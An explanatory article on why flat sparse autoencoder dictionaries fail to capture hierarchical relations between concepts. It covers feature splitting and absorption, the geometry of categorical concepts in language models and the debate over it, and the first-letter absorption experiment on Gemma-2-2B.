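# Why flat sparse dictionaries miss the hierarchy among learned concepts

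## What a sparse autoencoder learns and which relations it leaves out

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that researchers train to describe the internal activity of a larger one using a long list of learned features, only a few of which are active at any moment. In language models, many of these features match things a person can name, such as Arabic script, marriage or the Golden Gate Bridge. That made SAEs a leading tool of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The list is flat, so it may hold one feature for dogs and another for corgis without recording that every corgi is a dog. Several research groups now argue that this omission distorts the features themselves, especially the general ones.

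### Activations as sums of directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector, and passes the result on to later layers. You can picture the vector as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic analyzed a one-layer model whose activation vectors had 512 numbers, one for each neuron in the layer.

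Reading such a vector neuron by neuron worked badly in that model. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A combination in fixed proportions is a direction in activation space, so researchers looked for directions. They also had some encouragement from earlier work on word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words, where simple addition and subtraction had been found to track meaning.

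Directions also have the convenience that they add up. If a token carries several features at once, its activation vector should lie close to the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the unit-length direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of that feature on this input, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The full set of features is called the dictionary.

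### How the autoencoder works

An SAE has to find both the directions and the strengths, and nobody labels anything for it. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a list of strengths, and its decoder turns the strengths back into a vector. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the two steps are

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_d$$

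ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either silent or positive. The columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction penalises inaccuracy. The sum of the strengths, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the use of many features at once. Without the second penalty the problem would have no useful answer, because the dictionary usually has more features than the space has dimensions, so countless combinations of features can rebuild any given vector. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 512 neurons. Sparsity narrows the choice and pushes each feature to specialise on a single recurring pattern. *Decomposing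 Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where the inputs are pixels rather than words, gives this specialisation as the rationale for sparsity.

Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and set a quota. A TopK SAE computes all the strengths, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathrm{SAE}_k(\mathbf{x}) = D\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(E(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}))\big)$$

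$E$ and $D$ are the encoder and decoder matrices, and LeakyReLU is a ReLU that lets through a small fraction of each negative value. The loss is then just the reconstruction error. A variant called BatchTopK applies the quota to a whole batch of inputs, so that more complex inputs can use more features. The average number of active features per input is called L0, and in a TopK SAE it equals $k$.

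For example, take a two-dimensional space and a dictionary of three features: "dog" with direction $(1, 0)$, "whatever sets corgis apart from other dogs" with direction $(0, 1)$, and "corgi" with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the activation vector is $(3.1, 3.9)$, and the encoder has no offsets and measures how far the vector extends along each direction. The strengths are then 3.1, 3.9 and $0.6 \times 3.1 + 0.8 \times 3.9 = 4.98$. With $k = 1$, the encoder keeps only the "corgi" feature, and the decoder returns $4.98 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.988, 3.984)$. The squared error is about 0.02, less than a thousandth of the squared length of the original vector.

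The same dictionary also allows a perfect reconstruction with two active features, 3.1 of "dog" and 3.9 of the corgi difference. Its penalised loss is $7\lambda$, against $0.02 + 4.98\lambda$ for "corgi" alone, so the less accurate description has the lower loss when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.01. In that description the "dog" feature is inactive even though a dog is present.

### Holding two concepts and relating them

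The concept "dog" subsumes "corgi" because everything that falls under the child concept also falls under the parent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes this relation in terms of sets, where the broader concept's set contains the narrower one's. In an ideal dictionary, the "dog" feature would be active on every input that activates "corgi".

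A dictionary can contain one feature active on all dogs and another active only on corgis without recording that corgi implies dog. A standard SAE has nowhere to record that relation. Reordering its features, while keeping each feature's encoder and decoder weights together, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A feature's position in the list therefore carries no information, and the SAE stores nothing about a feature beyond its own weights.

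The learned weights hold some information about how concepts are related, but they don't show which concept subsumes the other. Bricken and colleagues found that similar features have directions at small angles to one another, but angles are symmetric and subsumption is not: corgi implies dog, but dog does not imply corgi. Activation coverage is a directional measure, defined as the share of the proposed child's active inputs on which the proposed parent is also active. However, Cao and Thai (2026) found in *Tree SAE* that high coverage often pairs features for unrelated concepts. A feature that is active on nearly every input, for example, will cover almost any other. Coverage can also be low for a pair that does belong together, as when "dog" is inactive on corgis in the toy case, a failure researchers call feature absorption. Recovering relations therefore depends in practice on learning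 the features well, because a relation is difficult to recover when one of its features is missing or is inactive on inputs where it should be active.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) address this omission in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, writing that dictionary learning "neither exploits nor represents" the semantic relations between the concepts it learns. Besides not representing these relations, a standard SAE doesn't exploit them in training, because it learns each feature as a separate item. An autoencoder that could use the fact that corgis, greyhounds and shih tzus are all dogs might learn what they have in common once and use its narrow features for the differences.

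Muchane and colleagues connect this to a trade-off that everyone who trains an SAE faces. Small dictionaries reconstruct poorly, while larger ones reconstruct better but add many features too specialised to be of much general use. They hope an explicit hierarchy would give the accuracy of a large dictionary while preserving the general concepts. This is an argument about design, and whether it holds depends on whether autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy do better.

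A tree may also be the wrong shape for the hierarchy. Bricken and colleagues traced features from smaller dictionaries to larger ones and found that features merged as well as split. Many of their features respond to a particular word in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematical prose. Such a feature belongs equally under "the" and under mathematics, but a tree allows it only one parent.

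### What goes missing

General features are the most direct loss. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of punctuation. A small dictionary might have one feature that is active on every punctuation mark. A larger one has room for separate features for periods, commas and question marks. It then drops the general feature, which would be a second active feature on inputs that one feature can already reconstruct. This replacement of a general feature by several specific ones is called feature splitting. The specific features tend not to overlap, since any input in the overlap would activate several of them at once and make the representation less sparse. Each may be interpretable on its own, but Bussmann and colleagues point out that the language model may be using the general concept that is missing from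 the dictionary.

The term comes from Bricken and colleagues, who took a much more optimistic view of it. In 2023 they compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features trained on the same layer. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a scheme for writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits, and it was active on every token of a base64 string. The middle one had three such features, and the largest had many more. Of the three, one was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third was harder to interpret, but the team eventually found that it was active on base64 strings that decode to readable text, a distinction they had not been looking for. They concluded that a small dictionary summarizes a model's features and a larger one adds detail, which would make the choice of size less important than it seems.

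That reading and the later, more pessimistic one are compatible. The three base64 features marked real differences in the data, but someone with only the middle dictionary would have had to find and combine all three to tell whether the model was processing base64.

Splitting also wastes space, because the larger dictionary repeats the general concept inside each specific one. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so the decoder direction for "comma" has to include the content of "punctuation mark", and so do the directions for "period" and every other mark. In the toy dictionary, the "corgi" direction already contains 0.6 of "dog", and a greyhound feature would need its own copy. Bussmann and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who doubled the size of a dictionary and found that only about a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts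 the smaller dictionary already covered, but more sparsely.

Muchane and colleagues looked for features duplicated across languages. They had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight strongest SAE features on the last token of each version. With an ordinary TopK SAE, the English and French versions differed by an average of 9.8 features out of a possible 16, so they shared only about three of their eight. Earlier work had found that language models share many features across languages, so much of this difference looks like the dictionary storing one concept several times. Some of it may have other causes, since a model also has to represent which language the text is in, and a translated sentence may end on a different word.

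A flat list also makes related features hard to find. One of the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in its own context, and nothing in the list connects one of them to the others. To see these families, the team had to build two aids after training. One was a two-dimensional map of the feature directions, and the other was a graph that linked features from different dictionaries when their activity was similar enough. They set the cut-off for a link at about 0.4 to keep the graph small enough to draw. Such a graph is useful for exploring, but its links depend on that cut-off, and they show similarity but not which concept includes which.

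Gaps in the dictionary might do the most practical harm in steering, where researchers add a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model runs. In 2024 Anthropic used a single feature to produce "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its chatbot that kept returning to the bridge. The method suits a single landmark better than a family of concepts. If the dictionary has split "dog" into breeds, the researcher must find and adjust the feature for every breed, and any breed they miss is unchanged. If the dictionary has a "dog" feature that doesn't activate on corgis, turning it down has no effect on corgis, because its strength there is already zero. It is less clear how often this spoils steering in practice. Bussmann and colleagues list steering among the uses for which larger SAEs become less reliable, but the improvements they emphasise for their own design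 are in probing, which means detecting a concept from the features, and in erasing chosen concepts.

### Dictionaries in late 2026

By the end of 2026, some researchers doubted that a learned dictionary is needed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellows programme, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A description made of readable neurons may still be very long. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token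 to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Another approach, used by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translates an activation vector into a passage of text, which can express more than a weighted sum of fixed features but sometimes contains invented details. The question of general and specific concepts also arises with neurons. In the image models that Cammarata retrained at different sizes, a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger network has many neurons for specific cars.

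## How language models encode kinds of things

The complaint that a flat dictionary stores "dog" again inside every breed depends on the language model's own vectors for "dog" and "corgi" sharing a component. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) worked out how the vectors for general and specific concepts should be arranged and tested the result on more than 900 concepts. They studied the end of the network, where the model selects its next token, because the mathematics is simplest there.

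### A vector for "animal"

By its last layer, a language model has turned the text so far, $x$, into a single vector $\lambda(x)$. It also stores a fixed vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary, known as the token's unembedding. The probability of each token depends on the dot product of the two vectors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')\big)}$$

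Adding a vector to $\lambda(x)$ therefore favours the tokens whose unembeddings point the same way. Under Park and colleagues' definition, adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely as a group. It should not change the odds between one animal and another, or the odds on anything unrelated, such as whether the next word is English or French.

Every animal word must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector. If "cat" had a larger one than "dog", pushing the model towards animals would also push it towards cats in particular, and the vector would be a mixture of "animal" and "cat". By the same reasoning, all non-animal words share a single value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The gap between the two values gives the vector a natural length as well as a direction, and subtracting one concept from another only makes sense if their vectors have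 lengths.

Angles need one more decision. You can stretch the space of unembeddings in some direction and shrink $\lambda(x)$ to compensate, and every probability stays the same while the angles change. Park and colleagues settle the matter by whitening, which subtracts the average unembedding and rescales the space until the vocabulary as a whole spreads equally in all directions:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

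To estimate the vector for a concept $w$, they take all the words under it in WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They then look for a direction in which those words sit close together and far from the rest of the vocabulary, using a variant of a standard method, linear discriminant analysis:

$$\ell_w = \big(u_w\cdot\mathbb{E}[g_w]\big)\,u_w, \qquad u_w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]}{\big\|\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]\big\|}$$

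Here $g_w$ is the whitened unembedding of a random word under $w$, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which is used because the matrix may not have an inverse. The "animal" vector thus comes from all the animal words, not from the word "animal" alone.

### What a child adds to its parent

Park and colleagues claim that the difference between a concept's vector and its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's. This is stronger than saying "corgi = dog + (corgi given dog)", since any vector can be written as another vector plus a difference. The vector "corgi minus dog" has one value on corgi words, another on other dog words and zero on everything else, so adding it to $\lambda(x)$ changes the odds that a dog is a corgi. By the definition above, adding "dog" must not change those odds, which requires "dog" to be perpendicular to the difference.

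Three dimensions are enough for an example. Let animal be $(1,0,0)$, dog $(1,1,0)$ and corgi $(1,1,1)$. Then

$$\text{dog}-\text{animal} = (0,1,0), \qquad (0,1,0)\cdot(1,0,0) = 0$$
$$\text{corgi}-\text{dog} = (0,0,1), \qquad (0,0,1)\cdot(1,1,0) = 0$$

The difference between a concept's vector and its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's vector, but the concept vectors themselves point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It is 0.71 for animal and dog, 0.82 for dog and corgi, and 0.58 for animal and corgi.

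With a fourth dimension for greyhounds, corgi becomes $(1,1,1,0)$ and greyhound becomes $(1,1,0,1)$. The two vectors share their first two entries, "animal" and "dog", which make up two thirds of each vector's squared length. Separate features for each breed would duplicate this shared part.

Sibling concepts form the corners of a shape. For example, if mammal, bird and fish are $(1,1,0,0)$, $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0,1)$, they form a triangle. Each side of the triangle is perpendicular to animal, $(1,0,0,0)$, so moving within the triangle changes the kind of animal but not whether something is an animal. Park and colleagues call such a shape a polytope, meaning a flat-sided figure with corners. They also prove that $k$ kinds form a simplex, the simplest figure with $k$ corners, if the model can adjust the probability of each kind independently. If three kinds lay on a single line, the model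 could not do this, because any move along the line that favoured the third would also shift the odds between the first two.

### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues ran their main test on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and representations of 2,048 dimensions. They kept every WordNet concept with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They repeated the noun part of the test on LLaMA-3-8B and got similar results.

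For each concept, they fitted the vector on 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out words averaged close to 1 for most concepts, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out scores fell to about 0. A direction fitted to some animals therefore picks out other animals too, so the model's unembeddings must at least partly reflect WordNet's categories. The cosine between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to zero across the hierarchy.

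In a further test, adding the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by an average of 5.13, and changed the log-odds of reptiles over mammals by an average of only −0.06. This measures the same geometry in other units, though it looks like an experiment on the model's behaviour. At the last layer, the change in log-odds is just the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembeddings, whatever the text was. The reptile-mammal change also varied across pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.22.

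The 50-word requirement limits the WordNet test to fairly general concepts. Even the narrower of the 15 concepts in the animal branch, such as "carnivore" and "even-toed ungulate", are much broader than a breed of dog. The corgi example extends the pattern to a more specific level than the test reached.

### Would nonsense categories pass?

The best-known objection came from two online posts, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and a longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. The critics reran Park and colleagues' code on groups of emotion words and on five meaningless groups, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The meaningless groups produced the same perpendicular directions and simplices as the animal groups. The animal groups also produced them when the critics replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random,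 untrained ones.

High dimension explains much of this. The cosine of two random vectors in $n$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.02 in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening pushes in the same direction, because it removes the correlations between coordinates. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make every token perpendicular to every other, and then any invented hierarchy would pass. The critics' example has six tokens, *a* to *f*, and declares the first three to be "bleggs" and *a* alone to be a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its tokens, "blegg" has a dot product of $1/3$ both with "lant" and with itself. It is therefore perpendicular to the difference, although the categories mean nothing. (The critics use sums instead of averages, for which this relation fails, but Park and colleagues' rule for the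 length of a vector gives the average.)

After this, the simplices no longer count as evidence, because a handful of points in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form one. The critics' finding that "joy" is perpendicular to "sadness" is a weaker objection. They argued that opposites should point in opposite directions, but Park and colleagues' definition requires the "joy" vector to give zero on every word outside the category, including sad ones.

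High dimension alone cannot explain the parent–child result. If a parent and child were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference would be about −0.71, because the difference subtracts the whole parent. The cosine is zero only if the child's component along the parent equals the parent. Park and colleagues found cosines far from zero when they replaced the parent with a random concept.

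However, the geometry can copy the hierarchy even if the words' vectors are random, because all the words under "mammal" are also under "animal", and averages over such nested lists are almost perpendicular in the required way. Park and colleagues derive this result, and their shuffled unembeddings scored close to zero, as predicted. They then drew 70% of the words separately for each concept, so that the lists were no longer nested. The shuffled scores moved to around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero. This control supports a more modest version of their claim, that word meanings contribute something that high dimension and nested lists do not.

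Similarity between sibling concepts is better evidence for the shared component that a dictionary would duplicate. In Gemma, the vectors for "bird" and "mammal" resemble each other, and nested word lists do not explain this because the two categories are separate. The resemblance disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings.

### Hierarchy from word counts

A simpler process than language modelling can produce much of the same geometry. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on which words appear near it. They measure how often two words occur together, compared with chance:

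$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ in the same stretch of text, and $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$. The measure is zero for words that occur together no more often than chance would predict. Nava and Wyart found that on average it falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps $d$ between two words in WordNet. Their fitted curve, $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, drops by about 71% with each step.

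The main axes of the word vectors can be derived from that decay. In a symmetric tree with plants on one side and animals on the other, swapping the two sides leaves every distance unchanged, so each axis can be chosen to have either identical or exactly opposite values on the two sides. The strongest axis has the same sign everywhere and varies only with depth in the tree. The next one separates plants from animals, and later axes separate birds from fish and trees from flowers. Broad splits come before narrow ones because they span more levels of the tree.

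Nava and Wyart tested this on 15-word trees, sampling up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. The leading axes matched the prediction much better than a shuffled baseline, both in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings. The match held with and without whitening, so part of the critics' objection does not apply to it. That part still applies to Park and colleagues' perpendicular differences, which disappeared when the unembeddings were centred but not whitened.

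Nava and Wyart then built vectors from the fitted curve alone, without a language model, and applied Park and colleagues' test with the separate 70% samples. The differences were again nearly perpendicular to the parents. Nava and Wyart conclude that the pattern does not require a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Their theory covers word2vec but not ambiguous words or how transformers train, so it does not establish how Gemma acquired its geometry. Still, a table of word counts has the same structure and involves no reasoning, so finding the structure in a model is weak evidence that the model uses it. The structure's origin hardly matters for a dictionary, which has to describe the overlap between related vectors either way.

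### From child to parent inside the network

SAEs usually work on a model's internal layers, where Park and colleagues' whitening does not apply. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchy there with a different method. For the prompt "Tokyo is part of", they take the model's internal state at the child, "Tokyo", in an earlier layer and its state at the parent, "Japan", in a later one. They approximate the computation from the first state to the second with a linear map, $W\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ is the child's state, and average the map over many examples. Inverting the averaged map gives each parent a direction among the child states, such as "part of Japan".

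They fitted separate maps for each level of the hierarchy in five domains: places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. They tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using only facts that each model could already recall. The test examples came from other branches of each hierarchy. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They scored the maps on accuracy and causality. Accuracy is the share of children for which the correct parent's direction has the largest dot product. Causality is the share of edits that succeed. For "Paris", an edit subtracts "part of France" and adds "part of Germany", and succeeds if the model then ranks Germany above France.

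On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 0.75 and causality 0.56. A linear classifier scored 0.55 and 0.35. Random directions of the same size almost never changed the answer, and shuffling the parent labels took accuracy below 0.02 in all four models. Sharing maps between domains did more harm to the edits than to the decoding:

| Maps fitted for Llama 3.1 8B | Number of maps | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
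| One for everything | 1 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| One per level | 3 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| One per domain | 5 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| One per domain and level | 12 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

A single map can identify many parents, but the directions that change the model's answers differ by domain. In some cases, accuracy is high but causality is very low. On examples that all four models answered correctly, Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 for accuracy on organisms and 0.12 for causality.

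Sakata and colleagues also changed only the direct parent and then asked about more distant ancestors. After they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. Across places where all three answers should have changed, the answer changed 30% of the time for the direct parent, 56% for the grandparent and 63% for the great-grandparent. The model connects the levels, but probably not by passing the change up one step at a time, because then the top level would be unlikely to change more often than the bottom.

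These maps are weaker evidence about geometry than they might appear. If "Tokyo" were "Japan" plus a perpendicular part, a linear map could remove that part and recover "Japan", but many other arrangements would also allow a linear map. Sakata and colleagues did not test whether the differences were perpendicular.

Context adds a further complication because the unembedding of "dog" is fixed, while the activations an SAE processes for the word vary with the sentence. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared the internal vectors of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt with those of the same words in prompts about, for example, their category or a typical situation. The words shifted in many directions, which makes the effect of context harder to subtract than a uniform shift would be. The strongest axis explained only 7%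 to 15% of the variation in these shifts across models and layers. Concrete words shifted more consistently than abstract ones, so "dog" may be an easier case than most.

### Features for the differences

Park and colleagues argue that, given their geometry, features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would point in such similar directions that an SAE might struggle to separate them. They suggest using one feature for "animal" and others for what distinguishes mammals and birds from other animals. These features would be just as easy to interpret and "cleanly separated". Later designs build this idea into the dictionary by giving each general concept a small dictionary of its own or by extracting features one after another.

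A flat dictionary could learn such features, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and describe a corgi exactly by activating all three. Giving each breed a complete feature instead of a difference would save only two entries, those for "dog" and "animal". But sparsity favours the complete corgi feature, as it did in the earlier toy dictionary. At unit length, that feature reconstructs the vector exactly with a strength of 1.73, while the three separate features need a combined strength of 3.

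Because a flat SAE records no relations between features, it can also activate "corgi given dog" on a cat, where the feature describes nothing. The two-thirds overlap in the example does not estimate how much real features share. SAEs generally measure error in the model's own coordinates, where the differences between unembeddings are no longer perpendicular. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the internal layers open.

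## How sparsity removes general features in the first-letter experiment

To show that a feature is inactive where it should be active, you have to know where it should be active. For most concepts in a language model, nobody has a list of those places. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) therefore studies the first letter of a word, for which the list is complete. For example, "starts with S" is a parent concept, and "short" is a child concept because every occurrence of "short" starts with S.

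### A task with known answers

Chanin and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, on tokens containing only English letters. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". The model is good at this task, so its activations must contain the letter in some form. The researchers took the activation vector at the token "dog" and compared two methods of reading the letter from it.

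One method was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. Each letter had its own probe, trained on 80% of the tokens and tested on the other 20%. A probe for "starts with S" is essentially a direction in activation space, and the further a vector extends along it, the more likely the token is to start with S. The probes served as the ground truth for what the activations contain, since a probe that succeeds on new tokens shows that the information can be read from the activations along a single direction.

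The other method was to read the letter from an SAE. For each letter, the researchers picked the feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and each had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. According to the online summary of *A is for Absorption*, the team tested more than 200 SAEs.

No SAE matched the probes. The features' errors depended on L0, the average number of active features. At low L0, a letter's feature was rarely active on words with the wrong first letter (high precision) but missed many words with the right one (low recall). At high L0, the pattern reversed. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was best at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also differed from letter to letter.

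Some of the missing recall is harmless. In one SAE, the concept "starts with L" had split into one feature for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Each feature alone misses many L words, but the split is easy to recognize, and the two features can be used together. The words that other features missed followed no such pattern.

### The word "short"

In one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, and it is active on "snake", "soggy", "steam", "soccer" and "sax". It is not active on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word.

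Another feature, 1085, is active on "short" instead. It responds to variants of that one word, including "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, compared with 0.52 for feature 6510. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S words, so the two features add similar amounts of "starts with S" to the reconstruction (about 5 × 0.12 = 0.6 for feature 1085, compared with 0.52 for feature 6510).

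Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses that contribution by ablating features, which means setting one feature's strength to zero while the model runs. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that nothing else changed, then measured how far the model's score for the correct letter exceeded its average score for the other 25. Removing feature 1085 reduced this lead by about 6, while removing any other feature reduced it by less than 0.5. When they took the probe's direction out of feature 1085 first, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect. The model's answer for "short" therefore depended on the "starts with S" component inside a feature that people would label "short".

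*A is for Absorption* calls this failure feature absorption. The general feature does not activate on some of its cases, and a more specific feature supplies its direction there. The specific feature usually, but not always, corresponds to a single token. In the online discussion of the paper, co-author Joseph Bloom described a feature for "assistance" that was also weakly active on "help" and had absorbed both "starts with A" and "starts with H". Bloom stressed that the fault lies in the SAE. The language model represents the S in "short" much as it does in other S words, so the probe finds it.

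### How often it happens

To measure how common absorption is, the team first had to set harmless splits aside. They trained probes on small sets of SAE features and enlarged the set one feature at a time. If an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split and added it to the letter's main features. They then looked for tokens that the ordinary probe classified correctly but on which all the main features were silent. Such a token counts as absorbed if one other feature has by far the largest ablation effect, at least 1.0 beyond the next, and a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The rate is

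$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Absorption was more common in the 65,000-feature SAEs than in the 16,000-feature ones, and more common at low L0 than at high L0. It varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. A larger dictionary has room for features devoted to more words, which would explain the effect of width if absorption requires such specific features. Raising L0 reduces absorption, but it also makes the letter features activate on many words that start with other letters. Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE is not enough to solve the problem.

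They also found absorption in SAEs, including TopK SAEs, that they trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

These rates are probably too low. The definition excludes a token if the main feature is even slightly active, or if several features share the absorbed direction. The definition also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it writes its answer, so removing a feature at the word no longer affects the answer.

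### Why the loss rewards a silent parent

Absorption lowers the loss that an SAE is trained to minimise. Suppose a child concept never occurs without its parent. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the direction of the parent concept and $\mathbf{f}_2$ a perpendicular direction for what the child adds, as in the geometry Park and colleagues proposed. The activation is $\mathbf{f}_1$ when only the parent is present and $\mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2$ when both are.

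A faithful dictionary has one feature for each direction and uses both when the child is present. An absorbed dictionary keeps the parent feature but changes the child feature's decoder direction to $\mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2$, so that the child feature can rebuild the whole activation alone. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. Suppose the parent is present on 30% of inputs and the child on 10%:

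| Input | Share of inputs | Active features, faithful | Active features, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

For this to work, the parent feature must be inactive when the child is present, even though $\mathbf{f}_1$ is still part of the activation. This is possible because the encoder and decoder have separate weights. The parent's encoder direction can be $\mathbf{f}_1-\mathbf{f}_2$, which gives $1$ on parent-only inputs and $1-1=0$ on inputs with the child, while its decoder direction is still $\mathbf{f}_1$ alone.

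Chanin and colleagues also prove that the loss falls at every point on the way from the faithful dictionary to the absorbed one. Their parameter $\delta$ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for complete absorption:

$$\mathbf{e}_1=\mathbf{f}_1-\delta\mathbf{f}_2,\quad \mathbf{e}_2=\mathbf{f}_2,\quad \mathbf{d}_1=\mathbf{f}_1,\quad \mathbf{d}_2=\mathbf{f}_2+\delta\mathbf{f}_1$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ stands for an encoder direction and $\mathbf{d}$ for a decoder direction. When both concepts are present, the parent feature has strength $1-\delta$ and the child feature has strength 1. The reconstruction is

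$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1+(\mathbf{f}_2+\delta\mathbf{f}_1)=\mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2$$

so it is exact for every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the share of inputs with both concepts and $p_{10}$ the share with only the parent, the average sum of strengths is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$$

In the example this is $0.4-0.1\delta$. The number of active features falls only when $\delta$ reaches 1, but the penalty on strengths falls steadily as $\delta$ increases. Training changes the weights in small steps, and because of this steady fall, every step towards absorption reduces the loss.

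Many SAEs require unit-length decoder directions, but the absorbed child direction has length $\sqrt{2}$. The child feature must then have a strength of 1.41 instead of 1, which raises the average sum to 0.34, still below 0.4. Absorption loses no accuracy here, unlike in the toy dictionary of dogs and corgis, where sparsity had to outweigh a small loss, so any positive sparsity penalty favours it.

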